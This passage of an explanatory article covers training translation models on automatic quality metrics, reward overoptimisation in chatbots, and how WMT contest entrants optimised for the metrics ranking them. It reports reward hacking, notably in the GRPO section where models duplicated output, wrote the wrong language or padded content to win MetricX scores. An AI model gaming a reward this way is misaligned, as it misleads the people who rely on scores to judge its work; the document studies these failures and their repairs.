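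Suppose a metric scores the correct translation D from the earlier examples higher than the mistranslation A, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Before training, both fractions are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of D and halves that of A, the bracket becomes 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.41. The weight on this pair's gradient also falls by a third, so pairs that the model still gets wrong have relatively more influence on training.

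But the loss depends only on the gap. It would also be 0.41 if the probability of D had halved and that of A had fallen to an eighth, even though the model would then be less likely to write the good translation. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which Xu and colleagues introduced for translation in 2024, guards against this by adding ordinary training on the preferred output. It also drops the frozen copy, which saves memory. *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024) compared CPO with plain fine-tuning, using xCOMET and COMETKiwi to choose the preferred translations.

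*Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that people notice the benefit of such training. The researchers, who worked at the translation company LILT, started from an NVIDIA model that translates English into 30 languages. In each of five rounds, the model generated 65 translations of each of 8,000 sentences. The researchers used the translation that COMETKiwi scored highest as the preferred output and drew the rejected one at random from those that scored clearly lower. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO, then used the improved model to generate translations for the next round. The training used only five target languages: Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

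COMETKiwi, COMET and BLEURT scores rose for all 30 languages, and BLEU rose for all but Hindi. Professional translators also used the MQM method to mark errors in 100 segments each of Japanese and Lithuanian, two languages not included in the training. The average error score fell from 6.3 to 5.2 in Japanese and from 6.4 to 5.0 in Lithuanian, and both drops were statistically significant.

Training on a metric can make a model more consistent in applying what it has already learned. Latvian adapts foreign names to its own spelling, so George Clooney becomes *Džordžs Klūnijs*. The original model did this only occasionally, but after DPO it did so almost always, even though the DPO examples included no Latvian. It must therefore have learned the convention earlier. Uhlig and colleagues attribute its earlier inconsistency to the original training data, which contain mismatched sentences, machine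 output and work by translators of varying skill. Ordinary training teaches a model to imitate all of this, while training on the metric favours the better translations. In a second model, they confirmed that DPO made the original training text less probable even as the metric scores improved.

Like the metrics that ruined NLLB, COMETKiwi fails to detect output in the wrong language, but nothing similar happened here. Uhlig and colleagues used a form of nucleus sampling, which probably kept the metric from scoring most bizarre candidates. The short training and the frozen copy, which discourages large changes, may also have helped.

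### Closing the holes in a reward

For languages with little data, models make more of the mistakes that QE metrics miss. In *Mending the Holes* (March 2026), Liu and colleagues used only source sentences and MetricX to train LLMs to translate between about 100 languages.

They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares several outputs for the same input. The model writes eight translations of a sentence, and each gets an advantage

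$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

where $r_k$ is its reward. Training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The method limits how far each update can change a probability, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

With MetricX as the only reward, the models found several ways to score well without translating well:

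- A very small model learned to write its translation twice. MetricX accepts an optional reference in the same input, so it apparently took the second copy for a reference, which the first copy matched perfectly. The model did this in every output. Larger models did not.
- Some outputs repeated or rephrased the source in its own language. In an English-to-Chinese example about the doorbell company Ring, MetricX gave an English paraphrase −0.66, close to the perfect score of 0.
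- Many translations were in the wrong language. For LLaMAX, an LLM with 8 billion parameters, the share rose from 8% to 92%.
- Others added or left out content. A translation of the same Ring sentence said that the doorbell was there to attract customers.

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward with two checks. If a language detector finds the wrong language, the reward is −25, the lowest score on MetricX's scale. Otherwise it is

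$$r = r_{\text{MetricX}} + 20\cdot\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The second term measures how well the words of the source and translation correspond. A program compares word vectors and links words whose meanings match. $P$ is the share of the translation's words that have a link, and $R$ is the share of the source's words that do. If a ten-word source has a ten-word translation with nine links, $P$ and $R$ are both 0.9, and the term adds 18 points. Adding five invented words to the translation lowers $P$ to 0.6, and the term then adds only 14.4 points. That loss of 3.6 points is larger than the margins by which MetricX had favoured some of the bad outputs.

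The word check let models score well by mixing languages, because a word copied from the source matches it perfectly. An ordinary language detector often misses this mixing. Liu and colleagues added a program that finds and removes foreign passages before the other checks.

The table shows what each part of the reward contributed for LLaMAX. The spBLEU and xCOMET scores are for translation into seven languages. Output in the wrong language gets the lowest xCOMET score. The reference translations averaged 62 tokens (words or word pieces).

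| Reward | Wrong language | Average length | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8% | 83 | 18.8 | 69.5 |
| MetricX | 92% | 40 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 4% | 79 | 13.7 | 73.0 |
| MetricX and both checks | 4% | 65 | 20.9 | 72.4 |

With the language check alone, the xCOMET score looked good enough, but spBLEU was still five points below the original model's because the output contained too much added text. Liu and colleagues therefore used spBLEU to choose the weight of 20 for the word check, accepting slightly worse scores on the learned metrics. spBLEU, which counts shared word pieces, is a crude measure of quality, but it detected a fault that two learned metrics had missed.

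Across 1,414 language directions, the full method raised LLaMAX's spBLEU from 17.3 to 19.5. The average score from Gemini 3 Flash, an LLM not used in the training, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the outputs that scored highest out of 32 on the same reward, which produced about 70% of the full method's gain in spBLEU but only about a third of its gain in xCOMET.

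Native speakers compared translations from LLaMAX and the trained model without knowing which model had produced each. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and LLaMAX in 24%. For English to Kannada, the shares were 51% and 10%. The Kannada margin is hard to dismiss, even though the annotators came from the researchers' university lab.

### TranslateGemma and its human ratings

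Google trained a whole family of released models on metrics. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes how it adapted Gemma 3, a general LLM, in two stages, both of which involved MetricX. First, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 128 translations of each source text, MetricX picked the best, and Gemma learned from these along with some human translations. Reinforcement learning followed, with five rewards added together:

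- MetricX, used without a reference
- AutoMQM, an LLM trained to mark errors as MQM annotators do
- chrF, computed against the translations from Gemini
- an LLM judge that marks wording a native speaker wouldn't use
- a general reward model for other abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions

AutoMQM and the naturalness judge mark particular words, so training can penalise those words rather than the whole translation. Combining five rewards also helps avoid the problem seen in the hotel review, because a translation that gets an undeserved high score from one reward is less likely to get one from all five.

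Professional translators marked errors in translations by two TranslateGemma models and the largest Gemma 3. These are the MQM points, where lower is better, with each model's number of parameters in billions. The pairs in which the larger TranslateGemma improved most on Gemma 3 come first:

| Languages | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
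| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 |

The 27-billion-parameter TranslateGemma clearly beat the Gemma 3 model of the same size in seven of the ten language pairs. It was about equal in the two pairs into German and worse from Japanese to English. So training on metrics, with enough safeguards, can produce large improvements that professionals confirm. But the comparison covers both training stages, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

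After training, the model mistranslated more names from Japanese to English but made fewer errors of other kinds. COMET has long been weak at judging names. If MetricX or the other rewards have the same weakness, the training may have traded accuracy on names for gains elsewhere, but the report doesn't trace the cause.

Automatic metrics and human translators disagreed about the 12-billion-parameter model. On a test set with 55 target languages, it beat the larger Gemma 3 on both MetricX (3.60 to 4.04, where lower is better) and COMET (83.5 to 83.1), and the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* describes it as surpassing that model. But translators gave the 12B model fewer error points than Gemma 3 in only two language pairs, the same number in one and more in seven. Averaged over the ten pairs, it had 7.9 points and Gemma 3 had 6.4. The two tests used different texts and mostly different languages,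 which may account for part of the reversal. A reversal would also be expected if training on metrics raises the scores more than it raises quality. COMET was misleading here even though it was not one of the metrics used as rewards.

### Metrics and the reward models behind chatbots

Chatbot developers had meanwhile built very similar tools, called reward models. These networks score a chatbot's answers, usually after learning from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to raise that score. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that metrics and reward models do the same job and that their developers keep repeating each other's mistakes. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. An influential 2022 paper on training language models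 with human feedback cited none of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation, which includes the experiments with BLEU.

To show what the separation costs, Gehrmann ran COMETKiwi on a test designed for reward models. The task is to say which of two translations people rated higher, and these are the percentages of correct answers on the harder examples:

| Judge | German–English | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
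|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| COMETKiwi (2022) | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

COMETKiwi has only 550 million parameters, but it was the best at evaluating translations into Chinese and nearly the best for German. It did much worse on translations into English, so the result supports using metrics alongside general models more than replacing those models with metrics. *MetaMetrics* (Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) took a step towards connecting translation metrics and reward models with a method that combines existing metrics to match human preferences. The method did well on tests of translation metrics and on a test of reward models, though with a different combination for each.

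A translation metric judges one task, for which professionals can mark errors using shared definitions. A chatbot's reward model, by contrast, has to judge many tasks, as well as whether the chatbot should have refused a request, which depends on each company's policy. Gehrmann therefore doubts that general tests of reward models are very informative.

Research on chatbots has measured something that the translation studies only observed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model for the small models' scores and tracked what the large one thought of the results. When they picked the best of $n$ answers, its score closely followed

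$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the output has moved from that of the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. Quality by this measure rises at first, peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, while the small model's score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a different form that also rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less severe. A penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one in GRPO, had much the same effect as stopping early.

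He and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in some of their translation models, using BLEURT as a stand-in for human judgement. The reward does not show when the peak has passed, so developers need another measure to decide when to stop. He and colleagues chose among successive versions of each model by scoring them on separate text, with BLEURT as the main metric.

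## When contest entrants optimise the scores that rank them

WMT's organisers also use automatic metrics to sort the entries, so an entrant can train a system on much the same scores. In 2025 the contest had 36 systems from participants and 24 added by the organisers, mostly general LLMs. People couldn't judge all 60 in every language, so the organisers used a combined automatic score called AutoRank to choose which ones people would judge.

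### How AutoRank worked

WMT had used a simpler version in 2024. For 2025, Kocmi and colleagues combined five scores:

- xCOMET-XL and MetricX-24, trained metrics that compare the output with a reference
- CometKiwi-XL, a trained metric that uses no reference
- GEMBA-ESA, an LLM judge that sees no reference, run once with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and once with Command A, a model from the company Cohere

They hoped that metrics that use reference translations and metrics that don't would make up for each other's failures. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had shown that these metrics work, they used only chrF++, which counts shared characters and words.

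The five metrics have different scales, so AutoRank first rescales each one. If $x_s$ is the average score of system $s$ on a metric, the rescaled score is

$$z_s=\frac{x_s-\text{median}(x)}{\max(x)-Q_{25}(x)}$$

where $Q_{25}$ is the score that a quarter of the systems fall below. AutoRank then averages the five values of $z_s$ and stretches the averages so that the best of $N$ systems gets 1 and the worst gets $N$. The distances between systems survive, so a system at 1.0 with its nearest rival at 4.2 has a clear lead.

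Dividing by the distance from the best system's score to the 25th percentile prevents a few terrible systems from compressing the other systems' scores into a narrow range, but a system with an unusually high score can still do so.

The 2025 results for English to Egyptian Arabic show how the parts of the score combine. The table compares Shy-hunyuan-MT, an entry built on a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent's Hunyuan family, with GPT-4.1, which was both a contestant and a judge. The raw scores come from *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, and the rescaled scores are calculated from them using the formula.

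| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT | GPT-4.1 | Median of 37 systems | Rescaled, Shy-hunyuan-MT | Rescaled, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.265 | 0.247 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.534 | 0.552 | 0.80 | −0.14 |
| MetricX-24 | −5.7 | −7.8 | −8.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| GEMBA-ESA, Command A | 76.3 | 78.4 | 67.7 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| GEMBA-ESA, GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.1 | 64.1 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
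| Average | | | | 0.62 | 0.27 |

Both LLM judges ranked GPT-4.1 above Shy-hunyuan-MT, but the scores from the three trained metrics outweighed theirs. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first with an AutoRank of 1.0, and GPT-4.1 got 6.5. Human annotators then gave GPT-4.1 an average of 77.0 out of 100 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2.

The likely reason for the 3.2 is that many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety. Kocmi and colleagues note that quality estimation metrics, which usually aren't given the target language, would probably miss this.

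AutoRank also determined which systems people judged. In each language pair, the organisers took the eight best "constrained" systems (open models with at most 20 billion parameters) and then the best of the remaining systems until they had about 18. For the rest, AutoRank was the official result. In Egyptian Arabic, nine of the 18 systems judged scored below 4 out of 100, while 19 others were not judged. One of these 19 was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The GPT-4.1 judge had scored it above an entry that people rated at 51.9, so people might well have rated it above those nine.

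The organisers knew that some entrants had optimised for the metrics in AutoRank. They included GEMBA-ESA partly to reduce the advantage of systems that use metrics to choose their output, but some entrants had already used GEMBA-ESA as a reward.

### First on the metrics, lower with people

Shy-hunyuan-MT led AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people judged, all except Bhojpuri. The table shows how human annotators rated it. A range such as 2–4 means that the organisers could not separate the system statistically from its neighbours, and human translations count as entries. Scores are ESA ratings out of 100, except in two pairs that use MQM error points, where lower is better.

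| Language pair | Human rank | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Korean (MQM) | 1–3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| English–Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English–Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 2–3 | 91.8 | 92.9 |
| English–Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| English–Serbian | 2–4 | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | 3–7 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
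| English–Ukrainian | 4–5 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| Czech–German | 4–7 | 87.2 | 90.7 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English–Maasai | 6 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 19 | 1.7 | 94.9 |

Kocmi and colleagues describe the system's human results as "considerably lower" than those of the top systems. That description fits Icelandic, Estonian and the last three rows, but is too harsh for the upper half of the table. In seven pairs the system was first or second, or could not be separated from second place. It beat GPT-4.1, presumably a far larger model, in Russian, Czech and Chinese, and was the best constrained system in ten pairs. The system was strong, as its AutoRank indicated, but its lead was smaller than AutoRank suggested. For English to Russian, the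 runner-up had an AutoRank of 4.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 4.4, but human raters scored Gemini three points higher.

The developers fine-tuned the model and then trained it with GRPO, the policy-gradient method that compares several translations of the same sentence. According to Kocmi and colleagues, the reward came from xCOMET-XXL and GEMBA, with the LLM DeepSeek V3 as GEMBA's judge. xCOMET-XXL is a larger version of a metric in AutoRank, and the GEMBA judge uses AutoRank's other main method with a different LLM. Kocmi and colleagues say only that this "may" explain the gap between the rankings.

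Two of the results need some other explanation. AutoRank for Maasai consisted of chrF++ alone, so no learned metric put Shy-hunyuan-MT first there. Even the human translation into Maasai scored only 9.6, and annotators hardly agreed with one another, so the ranking means little. In Egyptian Arabic, annotators rated an online translation service and an unmodified open model, AyaExpanse-8B, even lower than Shy-hunyuan-MT, so a system can write the wrong variety of Arabic without any training on metrics.

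Other entries also ranked lower with annotators than on AutoRank. In2x, which picked its translations with MBR decoding, was second on AutoRank for English to Japanese but shared places 9 to 16 in the annotators' ranking. Claude 4, which the organisers ran without any tuning, rose from 8.7 on AutoRank to a shared third place for Russian. But Algharb also picked translations by metric, using both MBR decoding and quality estimation, and it came first with annotators for English to Chinese after an AutoRank of 4.2.

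### Which metrics went wrong

The organisers published each system's score on each metric, so readers can check which parts of AutoRank matched the human rankings. The next table shows the share of system pairs that each metric puts in the same order as the human annotators did, with ties counting as half. It covers 19 systems for Czech and 18 for Egyptian Arabic.

| Metric | English–Czech | English–Egyptian Arabic |
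|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-ESA, GPT-4.1 | 91% | 78% |
| GEMBA-ESA, Command A | 90% | 65% |
| MetricX-24 | 70% | 35% |
| xCOMET-XL | 66% | 29% |
| CometKiwi-XL | 62% | 17% |
| AutoRank | 81% | 40% |

For Arabic, the trained metrics did much worse than guessing, and AutoRank followed them. Czech is a more useful case because dialect played no part. Either LLM judge alone would have been a better guide for Czech than all five metrics combined. Averaging helps if the metrics make independent mistakes, but the three trained metrics made similar ones and supplied three of the five scores.

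In Czech, the trained metrics were less reliable when comparing a general LLM with a system adapted for translation. Seven of the 19 systems were general LLMs that the organisers had run without adaptation, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and DeepSeek V3, and the other 12 were adapted for translation. Among the seven, the trained metrics agreed with the annotators on 81% to 88% of pairs. In the 83 comparisons between a general LLM and an adapted system, xCOMET-XL got 36 wrong, each time scoring the adapted system higher. The GPT-4.1 judge got six wrong, three in each direction. Laniqo, an entry that used MBR decoding and quality estimation, had the second highest xCOMET-XL score but ranked 17th in the human evaluation.

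We would expect this result if entrants had optimised for trained metrics. It would also fit a milder explanation, that systems specialised for translation happen to write in a style these metrics score highly. The two explanations are hard to separate because metrics influence systems in many ways. Fifteen teams reported elaborate filtering of their training data, for instance with CometKiwi or an LLM judge, and the organisers supplied CometKiwi scores for the recommended data. One annotator judged all the Czech output, which is another reason for caution about the exact figures.

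Kocmi and colleagues also tested whether copying the source text raises a system's CometKiwi-XL score, and found that it didn't. Untranslated text averaged 0.23, compared with 0.55 for the reference translations, and mixtures of the two scored in between.

### The rules for 2026

For the next contest, WMT (2026) announced that it would not publish a preliminary ranking based on automatic scores or use metrics to drop weak entries. AutoRank had served both purposes in 2025. People would judge every system that wasn't obviously broken, though WMT reserved the right to change this if it received an extremely high number of submissions. The announcement does not link these changes to Shy-hunyuan-MT's results, and it even recommends that system to entrants as a starting point.

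Other changes made automatic scoring harder. Eleven of the 23 language pairs were new, including English into Kazakh, Belarusian and Armenian. The organisers encouraged translators to produce references by correcting machine output, and many pairs had no human reference. Entrants also had to follow instructions about style, terminology or file format, and ignoring an instruction counted as a translation error.

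Even with everything judged by hand, some ranks depend on how the ratings are averaged. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated results from the released ratings, which cover 48 systems. Human translators who corrected machine output come eighth if every rated segment counts equally, but second if the segments of each document are averaged first. Most such shifts come from spoken material, because each transcript is a single segment while a software document can have 37. Translations that people made from scratch come first either way.

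### Character counting ahead of COMET

The organisers again tested metrics against the human ratings. *Hy-MT3* reprints results from their findings, averaged over eight translation directions:

| Metric | Uses a reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
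| spBLEU | yes | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| GEMBA variant, Llama 3.3 70B | no | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| xCOMET-XXL | yes | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | no | 0.724 | 0.426 |

At system level, two metrics that only count matching characters or word pieces agreed with human judgements better than any of the COMET metrics, reversing the organisers' 2022 result. As late as 2024, COMET had also agreed with human judgements much better than chrF in comparisons between one COMET-optimised entry and its rivals. Because those comparisons involve a single entry, the size of the reversal is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

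In 2025 Lavie et al. found that the leading LLM judges trailed older reference-based metrics at segment level, but in 2026 the leading judges were ahead at both levels. The choice of model matters a great deal, since the judge built on the older Llama 3.3 did worse than chrF on both measures.

Evidence from the year before suggests that the trained metrics already agreed poorly with human judgements. Kanojia and colleagues ran three of them, without reference translations, on nearly 26,000 translations from 37 systems, using translations that people had judged in 2025. In seven language pairs, the average Kendall's tau between metric and human rankings was 0.29 for MetricX-24, 0.17 for CometKiwi-XL and 0.12 for xCOMET-XL. A tau of 0.12 means that the two rankings agree on the order of 56% of pairs. The correlations would probably be higher for an unselected field, because AutoRank had mostly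 let through systems that these metrics scored well, and a narrow range of scores lowers correlation. This selection also makes it risky to compare the 2025 figures with those from 2026, when people judged weak systems too.

### Testing the explanations

Several things changed at once, so the drop in the COMET metrics need not be the result of optimisation.

**Long passages.** Developers trained these metrics mostly on sentences, but the contests now use paragraphs and documents. Because COMET averages word vectors, a mistake should count for less in a longer text. But this would mainly add noise to the scores of single passages, where COMET-22 is still slightly ahead of chrF. It falls behind only when each system's scores are added up. Random errors tend to cancel out in such a total, so COMET-22's remaining errors must favour some systems over others, and length alone doesn't explain why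 they would.

Metrics can fail badly on new languages. Many of the 2026 language pairs had no human reference, so Kanojia and colleagues built substitutes. Seven models produced up to 26 translations of each document, and reference-free metrics chose the best. In the first version, which combined the rankings of MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL, a language detector flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen documents as being in the wrong language. Nine of those were false alarms about Indonesian. Of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Of those that should have been in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian.

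Comparing the top candidates with one another, as MBR decoding does, left 87 flagged documents, because several candidates could be in the same wrong language and raise each other's scores. Subtracting a penalty based on the language detector's confidence left none. New languages can't be the whole explanation for the low correlations in 2025 either, because the seven pairs that had them were mostly long-established, such as English into Russian, Chinese and Japanese.

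**Machine-made references.** If references resemble machine output, chrF might simply be measuring which systems resemble the models behind them. Kanojia and colleagues checked this on 1,363 segments that also had a human translation made from scratch. Ranking 30 systems by chrF gave a tau of 0.83 with their machine-made references and 0.82 with the human ones, so chrF's good result doesn't depend on the machine-made references, at least in the six language pairs that allowed the test. chrF is still biased towards the models behind the references. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 23% of them, and it came first on chrF but eighth with annotators.

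COMETKiwi-22, which doesn't use a reference translation, came last by a wide margin, and COMET-22, which has a similar encoder and does use one, did much better. But the two best judges in the table had no reference either. Lacking a reference evidently handicaps a small trained network much more than a strong LLM, which can read the source and is told which language to check.

The substitute references provide the best test of optimisation for the metrics. Their final version relied mainly on MetricX-24, with the language penalty, and kept candidates from general models (GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and from open models, most of them specialised for translation. WMT's annotators rated this version as if it were another entry. The table compares the ratings on the segments from each source with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own entry on the same segments.

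| The metric had chosen | Segments | Rating of the chosen translations | Rating of Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,912 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| An open model | 2,541 | 65.2 | 82.5 |

Gemini's ratings are almost the same in both rows, so the second row's texts were no harder. MetricX-24 had passed over much better translations in that row. It most often chose TranslateGemma (809 documents), which Google had trained with MetricX as a reward. The second largest open contributor, HY-MT1.5, belongs to the same Tencent family as Shy-hunyuan-MT.

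As in the Czech results of 2025, trained metrics overrate systems specialised for translation, here with different systems, languages and annotators. Optimisation is a good explanation for part of this but not all of it, because BERTScore, which isn't trained on human ratings and is rarely a target, did about as badly at system level as COMET-22. Both metrics use the XLM-RoBERTa encoder, so some of the weakness may come from comparing texts by that encoder's vectors at all. The published results also group all the open models together, and TranslateGemma's translations might have been bad for reasons unrelated to its reward.

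Results were worst for spoken material, where annotators rated the open-model translations chosen by the metric about 25 points below Gemini's. Long passages don't explain the gap, because Kanojia and colleagues had scored the transcripts one utterance at a time. Speech recognition errors may explain it, since annotators judged the translations against the original video, while the metrics used only the faulty transcript.

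### The new targets

Entrants have already started using the judges that now agree best with people. The University of Amsterdam's 2026 entry used LLM judges to choose among successive drafts, and Wu and colleagues also put the contest's own instructions for each text into the judging prompt. Kanojia and colleagues found that the entry was one of the six strongest, so annotators still approved of translations chosen this way.

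Tencent's team has gone further in *Hy-MT3*, which introduces TransRubric, an LLM judge that checks translations against a list of criteria, and uses it as the main measure for developing new models. On the 2026 contest data, TransRubric scored 0.920 at system level and 0.744 at segment level, the latter slightly above the best official entry. These scores measure how well it ranks systems that nobody had yet tuned to it.
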